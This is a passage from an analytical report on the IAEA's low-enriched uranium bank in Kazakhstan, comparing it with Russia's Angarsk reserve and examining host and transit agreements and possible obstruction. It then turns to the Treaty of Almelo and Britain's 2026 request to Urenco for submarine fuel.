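The IAEA had never bought enriched uranium in quantity, and the bank's stock became its largest purchase of any kind. In 2018 it chose two sellers, the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom. According to the IAEA, Orano's 32 cylinders reached the Ulba Metallurgical Plant on 17 October 2019, the day the bank began operating, and Kazatomprom's 28 completed the stock on 10 December. A Russian plant had enriched the Kazakh uranium.

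Countries that export uranium often keep a right of consent over where it goes next, and some wanted to keep that right over uranium they sold to the bank. Rauf recounts that the IAEA's staff objected because this would give suppliers the veto that some non-aligned countries had feared. The model contract for buyers still refers to the IAEA's obligations towards the states where the uranium originated or was processed. The staff believed that this wording referred only to the IAEA's own rules and gave those states no veto.

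Donations still pay for the bank. In 2015 the IAEA expected them to cover its first ten years of operation, but by October 2019 the IAEA was citing twenty years. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* says the original pledges should last until 2036. Low uranium prices in 2018 may explain the longer period, but the IAEA keeps what it paid confidential to avoid disturbing the market, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*. Member states pay no subscription, so the bank will need new money once the donations run out.

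Rauf complained in 2015 that the staff had not given the board the detailed financial plan it had asked for, and that the donors had not insisted on seeing one.

### What a country must show

The IAEA's Director General decides each request and keeps the board informed, but does not need its vote. The IAEA lists five conditions, which the board approved:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
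- The country cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection and will cover the uranium from the bank.
- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning the country.

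An earlier draft of the bank's rules required safeguards only on the uranium it supplied. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, pointed out that this would have let nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty buy the bank's uranium. The final version excludes them. India, which accepts inspection at only some of its plants, voted for the bank in 2010 even though it could not buy uranium there.

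### A country cut off by its supplier

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and buys all its enriched uranium from a neighbour. The two governments quarrel over a disputed election, and the neighbour stops issuing export licences. The reactor has enough fuel for ten months and then needs a reload of about 30 tonnes, a third of the bank's stock.

The neighbour is unlikely to admit that the election is the reason, and may claim instead that the customer paid late. Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted that the Director General could settle such an argument. The IAEA does not know the terms of fuel contracts, under which disputes usually go to a panel of three arbitrators, who can take months or years. The reactor would run out of fuel before the panel ruled, so the Director General would have to judge the neighbour's motives on incomplete evidence.

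The wording of the test has also changed. The 2009 draft excluded disruptions with technical or commercial causes, and Yukiya Amano, then Director General, still spoke of a "non-commercial disruption" in the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement* in 2015. The current list refers instead to exceptional circumstances affecting the availability or transfer of LEU. A war or a closed border would clearly fit that description, but a licence refused over an allegedly unpaid bill might not.

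The country must then show that it cannot buy elsewhere. A distant seller might offer the uranium at twice the usual price, or at the usual price but in fourteen months. The conditions do not define how expensive or late an offer must be before it no longer counts. They also do not specify whether the country should first try the other emergency sources, which include a Russian reserve, an American reserve and a British guarantee of enrichment services.

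The safeguards conditions look more mechanical. Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality* that they are largely objective because a majority of the board could reject a false accusation. But the last condition applies while the board is still considering an issue, before it has found any fault. If the neighbour or an ally sits on the board, it could raise a complaint about the customer's inspections, and the sale might then have to wait until the other members dismissed the complaint. The board normally meets once a quarter, so even a weak complaint could use up several of the ten months.

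Goldschmidt worried instead that an undeserving country might qualify. The annual finding covers only declared material, so a country could meet that condition while inspectors were still asking about uranium it had hidden. The final rules partly address this by blocking a sale if any safeguards issue is before the board, whereas the draft mentioned only a "specific report".

If the Director General approves the request, the country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the uranium leaves. NucNet earlier described the charge as the market price at the time of supply, which equals the restocking cost only if prices hold steady. A crisis serious enough to send a country to the bank could easily raise prices, and the IAEA has to set the bill before it knows what the replacement will cost. At the early-2011 valuation of the Russian reserve, 30 tonnes of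 uranium would have cost roughly $110 million.

The country takes ownership of the uranium, and liability for accidents, at the Ulba plant. A train then carries about 20 cylinders of it to a factory that can turn it into fuel. Orano's delivery to the bank took more than four weeks. The bank does not supply finished fuel assemblies, which are specific to the type of reactor. If the neighbour was also the only maker of the assemblies the country needs, the uranium is of little use until someone else can make them.

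The country may use the uranium only as fuel for the reactor that lost its supply. It needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich the uranium further, transfer it or reprocess the spent fuel. These limits also apply to plutonium that the reactor produces from the uranium. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls.

A fuel bank like the IAEA's would not have helped Iran in its 1991 dispute with France, because Iran had no working reactor to fuel. The dispute was also over an old contract, and the bank cannot enforce a shareholder's claim to a plant's output.

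### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia finished stocking its own reserve in November 2010, and it became available to member states on 3 February 2011, according to the IAEA. Anton Khlopkov describes its rules in Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute. The safeguards conditions are much the same as for the bank, and the Director General again decides without a board vote. The agency needs only "prima facie evidence" of a disruption and no clear information to the contrary. This would help the country in the example above.

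| | IAEA bank in Kazakhstan | Russian reserve at Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner before a sale | The IAEA | Russia |
| Who pays for storage | Mainly the donors | Russia |
| Who decides on a sale | The Director General | The Director General |
| Price | Full cost of restocking | Average spot price in the month before the request |
| Where the buyer takes over | The Ulba plant | The port of St Petersburg |
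| Who replaces the stock | The IAEA, with the buyer's money | Russia, after talks with the IAEA |

Russia owns the uranium until it reaches St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and almost immediately to the buyer. The IAEA wanted this arrangement because it minimised the agency's liability. The buyer pays the IAEA in advance, and the IAEA pays Russia.

The reserve was cheap to set up because Russia already had the uranium, worth about $300 million in early 2011, and a place to store it. The storage facility cost about $1 million, and upkeep costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

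Under the Angarsk agreement, Russia has no say in who receives the uranium and must issue the export licences promptly. But if Russia is the supplier that cut the customer off, it would also have to license the replacement. If it refused, the IAEA could complain that Russia had broken the agreement, but would own none of the uranium at Angarsk. The IAEA already owns the uranium in Kazakhstan, although that uranium still has to cross other countries to reach a buyer.

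The IAEA's bank probably holds slightly more uranium than the Russian reserve, although the bank's stated size is 90 tonnes and the reserve's is 120. The Russian figure is for uranium hexafluoride, which is about 68% uranium by weight, so the reserve contains roughly 81 tonnes of uranium. JAEA gives the bank's 90 tonnes as uranium alone. This is consistent with the bank's 60 standard cylinders, which hold about 92 tonnes of uranium when full. Harvey, writing before the purchase, expected the bank to be about half the size of the Russian reserve.

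### One reactor's fuel

The bank holds enough uranium to fill one large reactor from empty or reload it three times. Rauf puts the world market at more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than 1% of a year's supply. If each reactor needs one reload a year, the bank could supply a country with one reactor for three years, or a country with two for eighteen months. Ukraine, which had 15 reactors when it joined the Angarsk centre, could run them all for about ten weeks.

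Even these figures hold only if the customer can use all the uranium. To supply different types of reactor, Rauf suggested holding between 51 and 59 tonnes at 4.95% enrichment and most of the rest at 3.2%. A customer needing the higher grade could then use less than two thirds of the stock.

Defenders of the bank can reply that it only has to make political cut-offs pointless. A supplier that stops deliveries to one small customer is counting on that customer to give in before its reactor shuts down. If the customer can keep its reactor running for another year or more, it has time to find a new seller, and the supplier loses business without getting what it wanted. A small stock may be enough for that, and it also meets the board's demand that the bank not disturb the market.

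The bank works best for a country with one or two reactors. An American official told Horner that it was for countries just starting out, and that India's needs were already far too large for it. The bank would be much less useful if a major supplier cut off several customers at once. The first country to qualify could use up the stock, and the IAEA's published conditions include no rule for ranking competing requests. The IAEA would then have to restock from the same disrupted market.

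### No known sales

The bank's operator said that no country had asked it for uranium by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). No request had become public by December 2026. There is also no public record of a sale from the Russian reserve, but that is weaker evidence because it does not rest on a statement from the reserve's operator.

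The IAEA described its bank in 2010 as "designed to be used rarely", so a few quiet years are what one would expect. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is:

P(none) = e^(−λt)

The chance of seeing no requests in the bank's seven years stays above 5% unless λ is greater than about 0.43, or one request every two years and four months. Nearly sixteen years without a sale at Angarsk would lower the limit to about 0.19, or one every five years. The record is therefore evidence against frequent need, at least among countries that would qualify and choose to apply, but it is quite compatible with an emergency once a decade.

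We can learn much less about deterrence from the fact that the reserves have not been used. Suppliers may have held back because the reserves existed, or they may never have wanted to cut anyone off. In *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, Harvey foresaw in 2010 that few or no countries might take part if they thought the ordinary market was reliable enough. A country in difficulty could also have found another seller or decided that the bank would take too long. In each case, the fuel would stay in storage. Evidence for deterrence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a supplier's own papers showing that it dropped a threat because the customer could turn to the bank.

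The hardest parts of the procedure remain untried. No Director General is known to have ruled on a disputed cut-off, and Russia has apparently never had to license a shipment from Angarsk to a customer it was in a dispute with.

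## What Kazakhstan, Russia and China can do to the fuel bank

Uranium sold from the IAEA's bank has to leave a warehouse under Kazakh guard and then cross at least one other country to reach the ocean. The IAEA owns the uranium but has transit agreements with only two of Kazakhstan's neighbours, Russia and China. Kazakhstan has little to gain from taking the uranium. Russia is better placed to stop a delivery, and might have a reason to if it was the supplier that had cut off the customer.

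### Who owns, runs and guards the stock

The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed a host state agreement on 27 August 2015, and its full text is in the Republic of Kazakhstan's ratification law, *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). Under Article IV, the uranium is in the IAEA's legal possession and under its control. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it, even by passing a new law. Kazakh courts cannot interfere with it either, unless the IAEA waives its immunity in a particular case.

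The Ulba Metallurgical Plant owns and manages the fuel bank's 880-square-metre high-security warehouse, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, while Kazakhstan covers electricity, heating and local staff. Kazakhstan must ensure that the IAEA always has a licensed operator, and that someone carries out Ulba's duties if Ulba cannot.

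Kazakh law applies to the bank unless the agreement says otherwise. The IAEA describes safety and security there as Kazakhstan's "national responsibility", although Kazakhstan has to meet the agency's standards and amend its laws if necessary. Kazakhstan also provides the police and guards.

IAEA staff have a permanent right to enter the warehouse, and may lock and seal what is inside. Kazakhstan may escort them. Kazakh officials and Ulba's employees need the Director General's consent to reach the uranium, except for regulatory inspections, Ulba's agreed work and emergencies. Ulba must record each of these visits and report it to the IAEA.

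The IAEA may also install equipment to check that the stock is protected against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure". The IAEA's Russian text of the agreement, *Соглашение между Международным агентством по атомной энергии и Правительством Республики Казахстан* (2017), adds that installing this equipment does not make the agency responsible for physical security. The IAEA would probably find out about a seizure quickly, but it has no guards of its own to prevent one.

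If the stock caused a nuclear accident, Ulba would be liable as the operator, under an international protocol that Kazakhstan must keep applying even if it withdraws. Kazakhstan must also protect the IAEA against other claims arising from Kazakh mistakes, including Ulba's. Kazakhstan therefore has a financial reason to look after the cylinders.

Kazakhstan can also block an expansion of the bank. The agreement defines the bank as a stock of at most 60 full cylinders, which is the number already there. The IAEA would need an amendment, and therefore Kazakhstan's consent, to store more at Ulba.

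### Whose uranium is on the train

Kazakhstan promises not to obstruct the storage or movement of the bank's property. Article VI exempts the IAEA's exports from customs duties and from export bans and restrictions, so the IAEA should not need an export licence that Kazakhstan could refuse. The IAEA must send a list of the goods, in Russian and with customs codes, at least 90 days before a shipment, and name the means of transport and the border crossing at least 30 days before.

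The promise of free movement is subject to safety and security rules. An inspector could stop a train because of doubts about a cylinder, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the doubts were genuine. The IAEA may send its own experts to review safety, but only in consultation with Kazakhstan.

Ownership is also a problem. The exemptions cover the IAEA's property, but under the bank's sales terms the buyer takes ownership of the uranium at Ulba. Article VI bars the IAEA from selling property in Kazakhstan that it imported duty-free, unless Kazakhstan consents. Read literally, these provisions mean that Kazakhstan must approve any sale at Ulba, and that the uranium then leaves the country as the buyer's property, without the IAEA's exemption from export controls.

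Kazakhstan would have trouble defending that reading, since it agreed to host a bank that exists to supply other countries. It may also have consented in one of the technical agreements on running the bank. The clause resembles one in the IAEA's general agreement on privileges and immunities, which seems meant to keep duty-free goods off the local market. Still, in a legal study in Yudin's volume, written before the host agreement, Vovchok read the general clause as requiring the IAEA to get the host's permission for a sale in the country.

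The IAEA could avoid the question by keeping ownership until the uranium reached a port abroad. But it would then carry more of the risk of an accident on the way, which is presumably why it wants the buyer to take ownership earlier.

### Disputes and the end of the agreement

If talks fail, a dispute goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The Director General chooses one, Kazakhstan chooses another, and those two choose a chairman. If either of the last two appointments is not made within six months, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make it. Kazakhstan could therefore delay the start of a case by about a year without breaking the agreement. The agreement sets no deadline for a ruling and does not provide for an interim order to release a shipment. This procedure would be too slow to help a country whose reactor needs fuel in ten months,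 although the IAEA might later win compensation.

Neither Kazakhstan nor the IAEA can leave the agreement at will. It took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice before the term ends. The first notice deadline passed at the end of January 2026, and no notice has become public. If none was given, the agreement will run until early 2037. The two sides seem to be on good terms, as Interfax's *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036* (2026) reports that they signed a new plan for joint work in May 2026.

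They can also end the agreement at any time by mutual consent. Otherwise, one side has to claim that the other has committed a material breach, and give a year's notice. The accused side can take the matter to arbitration.

The agreement does not specify where the uranium would go afterwards. The IAEA would still own it, and the provisions needed to close the bank would stay in force. The IAEA would pay to move the stock abroad unless Kazakhstan's breach had ended the agreement, in which case Kazakhstan would pay. The stock would have to stay at Ulba until the IAEA found another country willing to take 60 cylinders of enriched uranium.

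Vovchok had warned that a host could end its obligations under the general immunities agreement by leaving the IAEA, unless another treaty repeated them. The host agreement repeats them, so Kazakhstan could not remove the uranium's protection just by leaving.

### Transit through Russia and China

Kazakhstan's only coast is on the Caspian, an inland sea, and of its five neighbours, only Russia and China have ocean coasts. The IAEA therefore needed transit rights before it could fill the bank.

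The IAEA's board approved an agreement with Russia on the same day as the host agreement, in June 2015, and the IAEA and Russia signed theirs the following week. The IAEA announced that Russia will ensure safe and secure transit for the uranium and related equipment under the agreement. *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic*, an entry in FAOLEX, a UN database of national laws and treaties, lists Rosatom as the responsible Russian body and describes the agreement as open-ended. The entry gives no terms for suspension or withdrawal.

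The IAEA also needed companies to carry the cylinders. It has a contract for transport within Kazakhstan with KTZ Express, a subsidiary of the state railway. In September 2018 it signed another with Tenex, which agreed to handle all the logistics of transit across Russia, according to NS Energy. Kazatomprom's cylinders came from a Russian enrichment plant in 2019. The French ones almost certainly crossed Russia too, since the IAEA had already hired Tenex.

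The agreement with China followed on 5 April 2017. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs provides the full text in *中华人民共和国政府和国际原子能机构关于经中华人民共和国领土过境运输往来于设在哈萨克斯坦共和国的国际原子能机构低浓铀银行的低浓铀的协定* (2021). China promises that nobody will interfere with the cargo or remove the IAEA's seals, and exempts the uranium from customs duties and trade restrictions. But the shipper needs approval from China's nuclear safety regulator and other authorities, and the agreement does not give them a deadline or limit their reasons for refusing.

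The IAEA must give China at least three months' notice of a shipment, pay all the costs and sign a contract with a company that the Chinese atomic energy authority selects. Either side can end the agreement on two years' notice. No clause allows China to suspend the agreement in the meantime, but the only remedy for a breach is consultation between the two sides. The agreement was to take effect once China had completed its domestic procedures and the host agreement was in force. The ministry's text records the signing but not whether China completed those procedures.

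| | Kazakhstan | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Forbidden | Contrary to the promise of secure transit | Forbidden |
| Refusing permission | Forbidden for the IAEA's property, subject to safety rules | Russia must ensure transit; FAOLEX lists no grounds for refusal | Trade bans do not apply, but regulators must approve the transit |
| Delay | Must complete procedures as soon as possible | No deadline in FAOLEX's summary | Must make timely arrangements |
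| Carrier withdraws | The state must still not obstruct movement | Rosatom remains responsible for carrying out the agreement | The state must ensure that its chosen company performs |
| Leaving the agreement | At the ten-year renewal, or after a material breach by the IAEA | No exit terms in FAOLEX's summary | Two years' notice at any time |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration | No procedure in FAOLEX's summary | Consultation only |

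Like the Kazakh agreement, the Chinese one covers only uranium that the IAEA owns. A buyer that had taken ownership of its cylinders at Ulba could not rely on the agreement's wording to get them across China.

### What Kazakhstan would gain and lose

None of the three countries is known to have obstructed the bank, so what follows is about what they could do.

Kazakhstan could easily seize the uranium, which its police already guard, but it would have little use for it. It has no enrichment plant that could turn the stock into weapons material and, for now, no working power reactor that could use it as fuel. The whole stock would be worth about $330 million at early 2011 prices. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and exports nearly all of its output, so seizing the stock would put a much larger business at risk.

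Kazakhstan would also lose its standing as a safe place for other countries' nuclear material. Its government evidently values that standing, since it has also offered to take Iran's enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

Kazakhstan would lose much less by delaying a shipment. A safety inspection could hold up a train for weeks, or KTZ Express could report that it had no suitable wagons. The host agreement lets the IAEA use Kazakh railways at the lowest rates that state bodies pay, but low rates don't help if no train is running. Since the state railway runs the network, the IAEA could not simply switch to a competitor. It could send the cylinders to the border by road, but that would also require Kazakhstan's cooperation.

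Kazakhstan has no obvious quarrel with the bank's likely customers, so it would probably do this only under pressure from a neighbour, and Russia has many ways to apply it. Most Kazakh oil reaches the sea through a pipeline across Russian territory. Rosatom also has a contract to build Kazakhstan's first large nuclear power plant, a two-unit, 2,400-megawatt plant near Lake Balkhash. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Kazakhstan partners with Russia for new nuclear power plant*, a Russian state loan will reportedly cover as much as 85% of the cost, and Russia will help with maintenance and fuel. Kazakhstan would find it hard to refuse a Russian request to delay some paperwork, and the request might never become public.

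### Russia as carrier and competitor

Russia could physically seize only the cylinders on its territory, perhaps 20 in a shipment for one reactor reload. It would gain nothing from taking them because it has far more enriched uranium of its own, and it could stop a shipment more simply by refusing it entry.

How much this would harm Russia's interests depends on the customer. If another supplier had cut off a country that has good relations with Moscow, Russia would have good reason to help. Rosatom sells reactors and fuel around the world, and carrying the uranium promptly would show that it honours its agreements.

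If Russia were the supplier that had stopped deliveries, it would already have accepted the damage to its reputation, and letting replacement fuel through would undo the pressure it was trying to apply. Tenex, the company under contract to move the cylinders, might also be the one that had stopped supplying the customer. It could delay the shipment without cancelling its contract, by reporting a shortage of approved wagons or waiting for a permit from another Russian agency.

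The bank ought to be able to handle this second case, because Russia is one of the world's largest exporters of enriched uranium. Unlike the reserve at Angarsk, the bank needs no Russian export licence. But a customer trying to avoid depending on the Russian government still depends on it if the train carrying the uranium has to cross Russia.

### China as the second route

Because the IAEA also has an agreement with China, a Russian refusal need not be final. China would have little reason of its own to block a shipment in a dispute between Russia and a small customer, but it might not want to offend Russia for that customer's sake. It could hold up the shipment without openly refusing, either by leaving the application with its regulators or by not agreeing terms with the IAEA for the transport contract. The IAEA could then only ask for consultations.

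Formal withdrawal would be a poor way to stop an urgent shipment because it requires two years' notice. The notice period also protects the IAEA if it has to leave Kazakhstan. If Kazakhstan and China both gave notice on the same day, the right to cross China would last a year longer than the host agreement.

Changing routes would take months. If the IAEA gave Kazakhstan the required 90 days' notice of a shipment through Russia, and Russia then refused to let it in, China would be entitled to another three months' notice. The journey could easily take a month, so the uranium would reach a fuel factory after seven months. A country with ten months of fuel would then have only three months to have the new fuel made and delivered. The IAEA could save three months by notifying China at the start as a precaution, and it could also negotiate the Chinese transport contract in advance.

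If Russia and China both refused transit, the bank would have no route left under its known agreements. They would be most likely to do this in a crisis that set both against the customer or its allies. Agreements with the two countries therefore protect the bank less than two unrelated routes would.

### The Caspian route since 2022

The war in Ukraine has made transit through Russia less dependable, even when Russia is willing to allow it. Kazakhstan used to send most of its uranium for Western customers by rail to St Petersburg. After the 2022 invasion, the large Western container lines stopped serving Russian ports, and insurers and banks became wary of Russian business. Despite the transit agreement, a country buying from the IAEA's bank would now have to find a ship, an insurer and a way to pay Tenex.

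Kazatomprom had already opened another route in 2018. Trains take uranium to Aktau on the Caspian, ships carry it to Azerbaijan, and it continues by rail to Georgia's Black Sea coast. The company relied on this route much more heavily after the invasion. The Canadian company Cameco, which part-owns a mine in Kazakhstan, chose in 2022 not to ship its uranium through Russia, but then waited months for permission to use the Caspian route.

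Kazatomprom's experience shows that the ports and railways can handle uranium, but its cargo was natural uranium concentrate. The bank holds enriched uranium hexafluoride, which needs stronger packaging and more permits because it could start a chain reaction or release toxic gas. Ulba is also across the country from Aktau, about 2,500 km away in a straight line.

The IAEA has no known transit agreement with Azerbaijan or Georgia. Some of the paperwork may become easier under common rules for members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Ratifies CIS Regulations on Radioactive Material Transport* describes these rules, under which members recognise each other's permits. Azerbaijan is a member, but Georgia left in 2009.

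Flying the uranium out is possible in principle. In 1994, American military aircraft flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of the Ulba plant with Kazakhstan's agreement. One reactor reload contains about fifty times as much uranium, in cylinders that weigh nearly three tonnes each when full. Any flight would also need suitable packaging and permission to cross other countries' airspace.

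Sanctions may complicate the use of the uranium after it leaves Kazakhstan. A 2024 American law bans imports of uranium enriched in Russia and allows waivers only until the end of 2027. After that, a customer whose fuel comes from an American factory would probably have to avoid Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders and ask for the 32 French ones, which are enough for only one reload.

There is no clear public sign that the IAEA has changed its transport plans because of the war, and it has kept the stock at Ulba. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023) describes Director General Rafael Grossi touring the bank in April 2023 with its 90 tonnes in place, and the operator gave the same figure in August 2024. The IAEA has not had to test a new route because no customer is waiting. Arranging a route in advance would take some negotiation but would remove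 the bank's most obvious weakness.

### A safe host in an awkward place

Kazakhstan's lack of an enrichment plant makes it a much safer host than a country with centrifuges. By Holdren's figures, the bank holds the starting material for up to about 180 bombs. A host with a large centrifuge plant could enrich enough of it for a first bomb within days of seizing the bank. Kazakhstan would have to build a plant first, which would take years and be hard to hide.

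Kazakhstan's status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps as well, because a host without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Vovchok counted this among the main requirements for a host. Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory, so countries that distrust the nuclear powers may find it easier to trust.

A host does not have to be landlocked to have these qualities. Vovchok notes that the IAEA's staff wanted the bank next to an enrichment plant or a fuel factory, where workers could empty and refill a damaged cylinder. Spain and Sweden have fuel factories and seaports but no enrichment plants or nuclear weapons, and both had already accepted the IAEA's general immunities agreement. But some non-aligned countries might have seen a bank in the European Union as one more store under Western control, and Kazakhstan was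 the country that volunteered when the IAEA asked for offers in 2011.

The IAEA could reduce the risk by keeping half the stock in Kazakhstan and moving the other half to a second host with a port. Each store would then hold 30 cylinders, enough for one reload, which takes about 20. If, for illustration, each store had a 10% chance of being blocked when a customer needed it, and the two risks were independent, the customer's chance of getting nothing would fall from 10% with one store to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) with two.

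The drawback is that a customer who needed all three reloads would have to get uranium out of both stores. The chance of that is 81% (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% from one store. The first reload matters most for a bank meant to keep a single reactor running while its owner finds another supplier. The IAEA would have to pay for a second warehouse and negotiate a second host agreement, and the benefit would shrink if one government had influence over both routes.

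## When a partner leaves, sells or wants a new purpose

Under its agreement with the IAEA, Kazakhstan can choose to stop hosting the fuel bank only once every ten years. Urenco's three governments have more freedom. The Treaty of Almelo took effect on 19 July 1971, and since its tenth anniversary any of them has been able to leave on one year's written notice. None has left, but owners have tried to sell their shares in the company, and Britain has asked for help with fuel for its submarines.

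### Leaving the Treaty of Almelo

Article XV requires the three governments to negotiate promptly over the consequences of a withdrawal, but sets no terms. Article XVI requires a protocol on assets and debts if all three agree to end the treaty, but not if only one leaves.

In the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, Article XVII keeps Articles V (secrecy), VI (nuclear weapons) and VII (safeguards) in force after a government withdraws. They apply unchanged until the governments agree on replacements, so a departing government could not escape them by prolonging the talks.

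Article XVII does not list Article III, which bars governments from competing with the joint companies, or Article IV, which limits what they may do with their partners' information. A government that left could apparently use what it had learned in the partnership to build a rival commercial plant, as long as it kept the designs secret and accepted safeguards. This possibility must have made the British and West German threats over the Brazilian order more alarming for the Dutch, whose own centrifuge the partnership had rejected.

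The treaty also does not require a departing government to give up its shares in Urenco, the English company that owns all the plants. Unless the talks settled otherwise, Britain could leave and still own a third of the plants at Almelo and Gronau, while Dutch and German owners kept two thirds of Capenhurst. But Britain would lose its vote on who may receive the technology.

### Fuel for British submarines

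Urenco announced Britain's request on 29 June 2026 and later confirmed that it concerns the Capenhurst site, according to Wyputta (2026), in *Deutscher Urananreicherer*.

British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain made highly enriched uranium for military use at Capenhurst's old diffusion plant until 1962, and has since relied on the United States. The United States stopped all production in 1992 and now fuels its own naval reactors from surplus stocks. It has hired a company to build a pilot plant, which suggests it does not expect to rely on those stocks forever. The International Panel on Fissile Materials links Britain's plan, first announced in November 2024, to doubts about future American supplies.

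Article VI of the Almelo treaty forbids the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The ban covers only that purpose, so the joint plant at Capenhurst could make weapons-grade uranium for a submarine reactor without breaking Article VI.

The safeguards in Article VII would not prevent this either, because they follow each government's own international obligations, and Britain's are light because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. It would have to keep the plant on the list of sites open to the IAEA, but the panel concludes that it could withdraw military material from inspection. Euratom safeguards also applied at Capenhurst until Brexit. The treaty provided for a review if Britain joined Euratom, but not if it left. Britain's own nuclear regulator now carries out the national checks there, according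 to the Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026), which prints the German government's answers to questions from the Left Party.

The panel thinks Urenco's other owners would probably not approve military production inside a company founded for commercial work. It considers a separate British plant more practical, because a state plant that makes fuel for the country's own navy is not a commercial venture and so falls outside Article III.

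Article VI would restrict a separate British plant even less than the joint one. Its ban on making uranium for weapons covers only the joint companies. Its other paragraph forbids helping states acquire a nuclear device if they had not exploded one before 1967, which does not cover Britain because it exploded its first in 1952. The panel reads the treaty as allowing Britain even to make uranium for warheads in its own plant. Britain has voluntarily stopped producing material for weapons, and the panel argues that Britain would need to prove that none of the submarine uranium was going into weapons.

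Article IV may be a bigger obstacle than the panel suggests. It limits the use of partners' information, and the governments can relax that limit only by agreement. Today's centrifuges draw on decades of German and Dutch research, so a British military plant would probably need such an agreement. Britain could argue that it would be buying finished machines rather than using its partners' information. A neutral body might never settle the question, because any of the governments can block arbitration on security grounds.

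| British option | Main obstacle in the treaty | Who could stop it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine fuel from the joint plant | None in Article VI | Urenco's other owners |
| A separate plant with centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) | Possibly Article IV | ETC's owners |
| A separate plant with British-built centrifuges | Article IV, if the design uses shared information | Perhaps nobody, if Britain blocks arbitration |

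The Treaty of Washington limits the American plant in Eunice to peaceful uses, which on an ordinary reading rules out enriching uranium for submarine fuel as well as for bombs. The United States is therefore less free to use the technology than Britain, which helped write the rules.

Even that broader wording left room for dispute. The Bundestag's *URENCO-Uran für Dual-Use-Atomreaktoren der USA zur Herstellung von Tritium für Atomwaffen* (2017) contains the Left Party's questions about the use of Urenco uranium in American power reactors that also make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. The treaty covers plutonium, which comes from the uranium, whereas tritium comes from lithium rods that the operator puts into the same reactor. Urenco (2017) had stated two months earlier that its American plant enriched uranium for civil power generation. The reactors did generate civil power,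 but this did not settle what else they could lawfully produce.

### Blocking the supply of centrifuges

Britain would probably want ETC's centrifuges for a separate plant, but the panel notes that the supply guarantee in the Treaty of Cardiff would not cover a military plant. ETC could therefore refuse to supply them if its owners told it to.

If ETC's two equal shareholders, Urenco and Orano, decide by simple majority, Orano alone can block a sale. France is unlikely to want Orano to do so, because France's own ETC-equipped plant at Tricastin already supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors.

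The Dutch and the Germans would find it harder to block the supply, because they act through Urenco's half and each country's owners hold only a third of Urenco. If Urenco's position also depended on a majority, Britain would need the support of only one of the other two. A lone opponent could block the supply only if the companies' internal rules required all the owners to agree.

### Dutch consent

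The Netherlands accepted the British request on the day it became public. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use its technology for national defence. Berendsen added that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, that this was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

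The letter did not name the source of the obligation. Helping a government build its own plant goes well beyond the joint companies' duty to meet enrichment orders from the three countries. The founding reservation could be the agreement that Article IV calls for. The panel could not establish whether anyone wrote the reservation down at the time, and a memo sent with the letter said further details had to stay secret. The Dutch government gave no sign that it would ask parliament to approve the arrangement.

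If the reservation is genuine, Britain is using a freedom it kept from the start, so it has not changed the partnership's purpose. Its partners accepted that freedom when they had the most power to refuse it.

Germany had made no public statement on the request when the panel wrote in the summer. In March, before the request became public, the government had told the Bundestag that it supervised Urenco with its partner governments to prevent proliferation, and left business decisions to the company. The panel suggested that the government might feel less pressure to comment because two utilities, RWE and E.ON, own the German third of Urenco.

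### The sale that never happened

By 2013 the utilities had wanted to sell for more than a decade, according to Hibbs and Rengifo, and Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power made them more determined. Britain also wanted to sell, to reduce its national debt. In April 2013 it announced that it would go ahead with selling some or all of its shares, after getting German and Dutch agreement.

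In 2012 the Dutch preferred to keep Urenco's ownership as it was, for security reasons. They changed their minds in May 2013, partly because the shares would fetch a better price if they were all sold together. The buyer would then control Urenco, which no single owner could do while the shares were split into equal thirds. Press reports named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

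All three governments insisted on protecting the technology, but the Dutch attached by far the most detailed conditions. They wanted the governments to be able to:

- approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and take away its voting rights
- veto later sales of shares and changes to the company's structure
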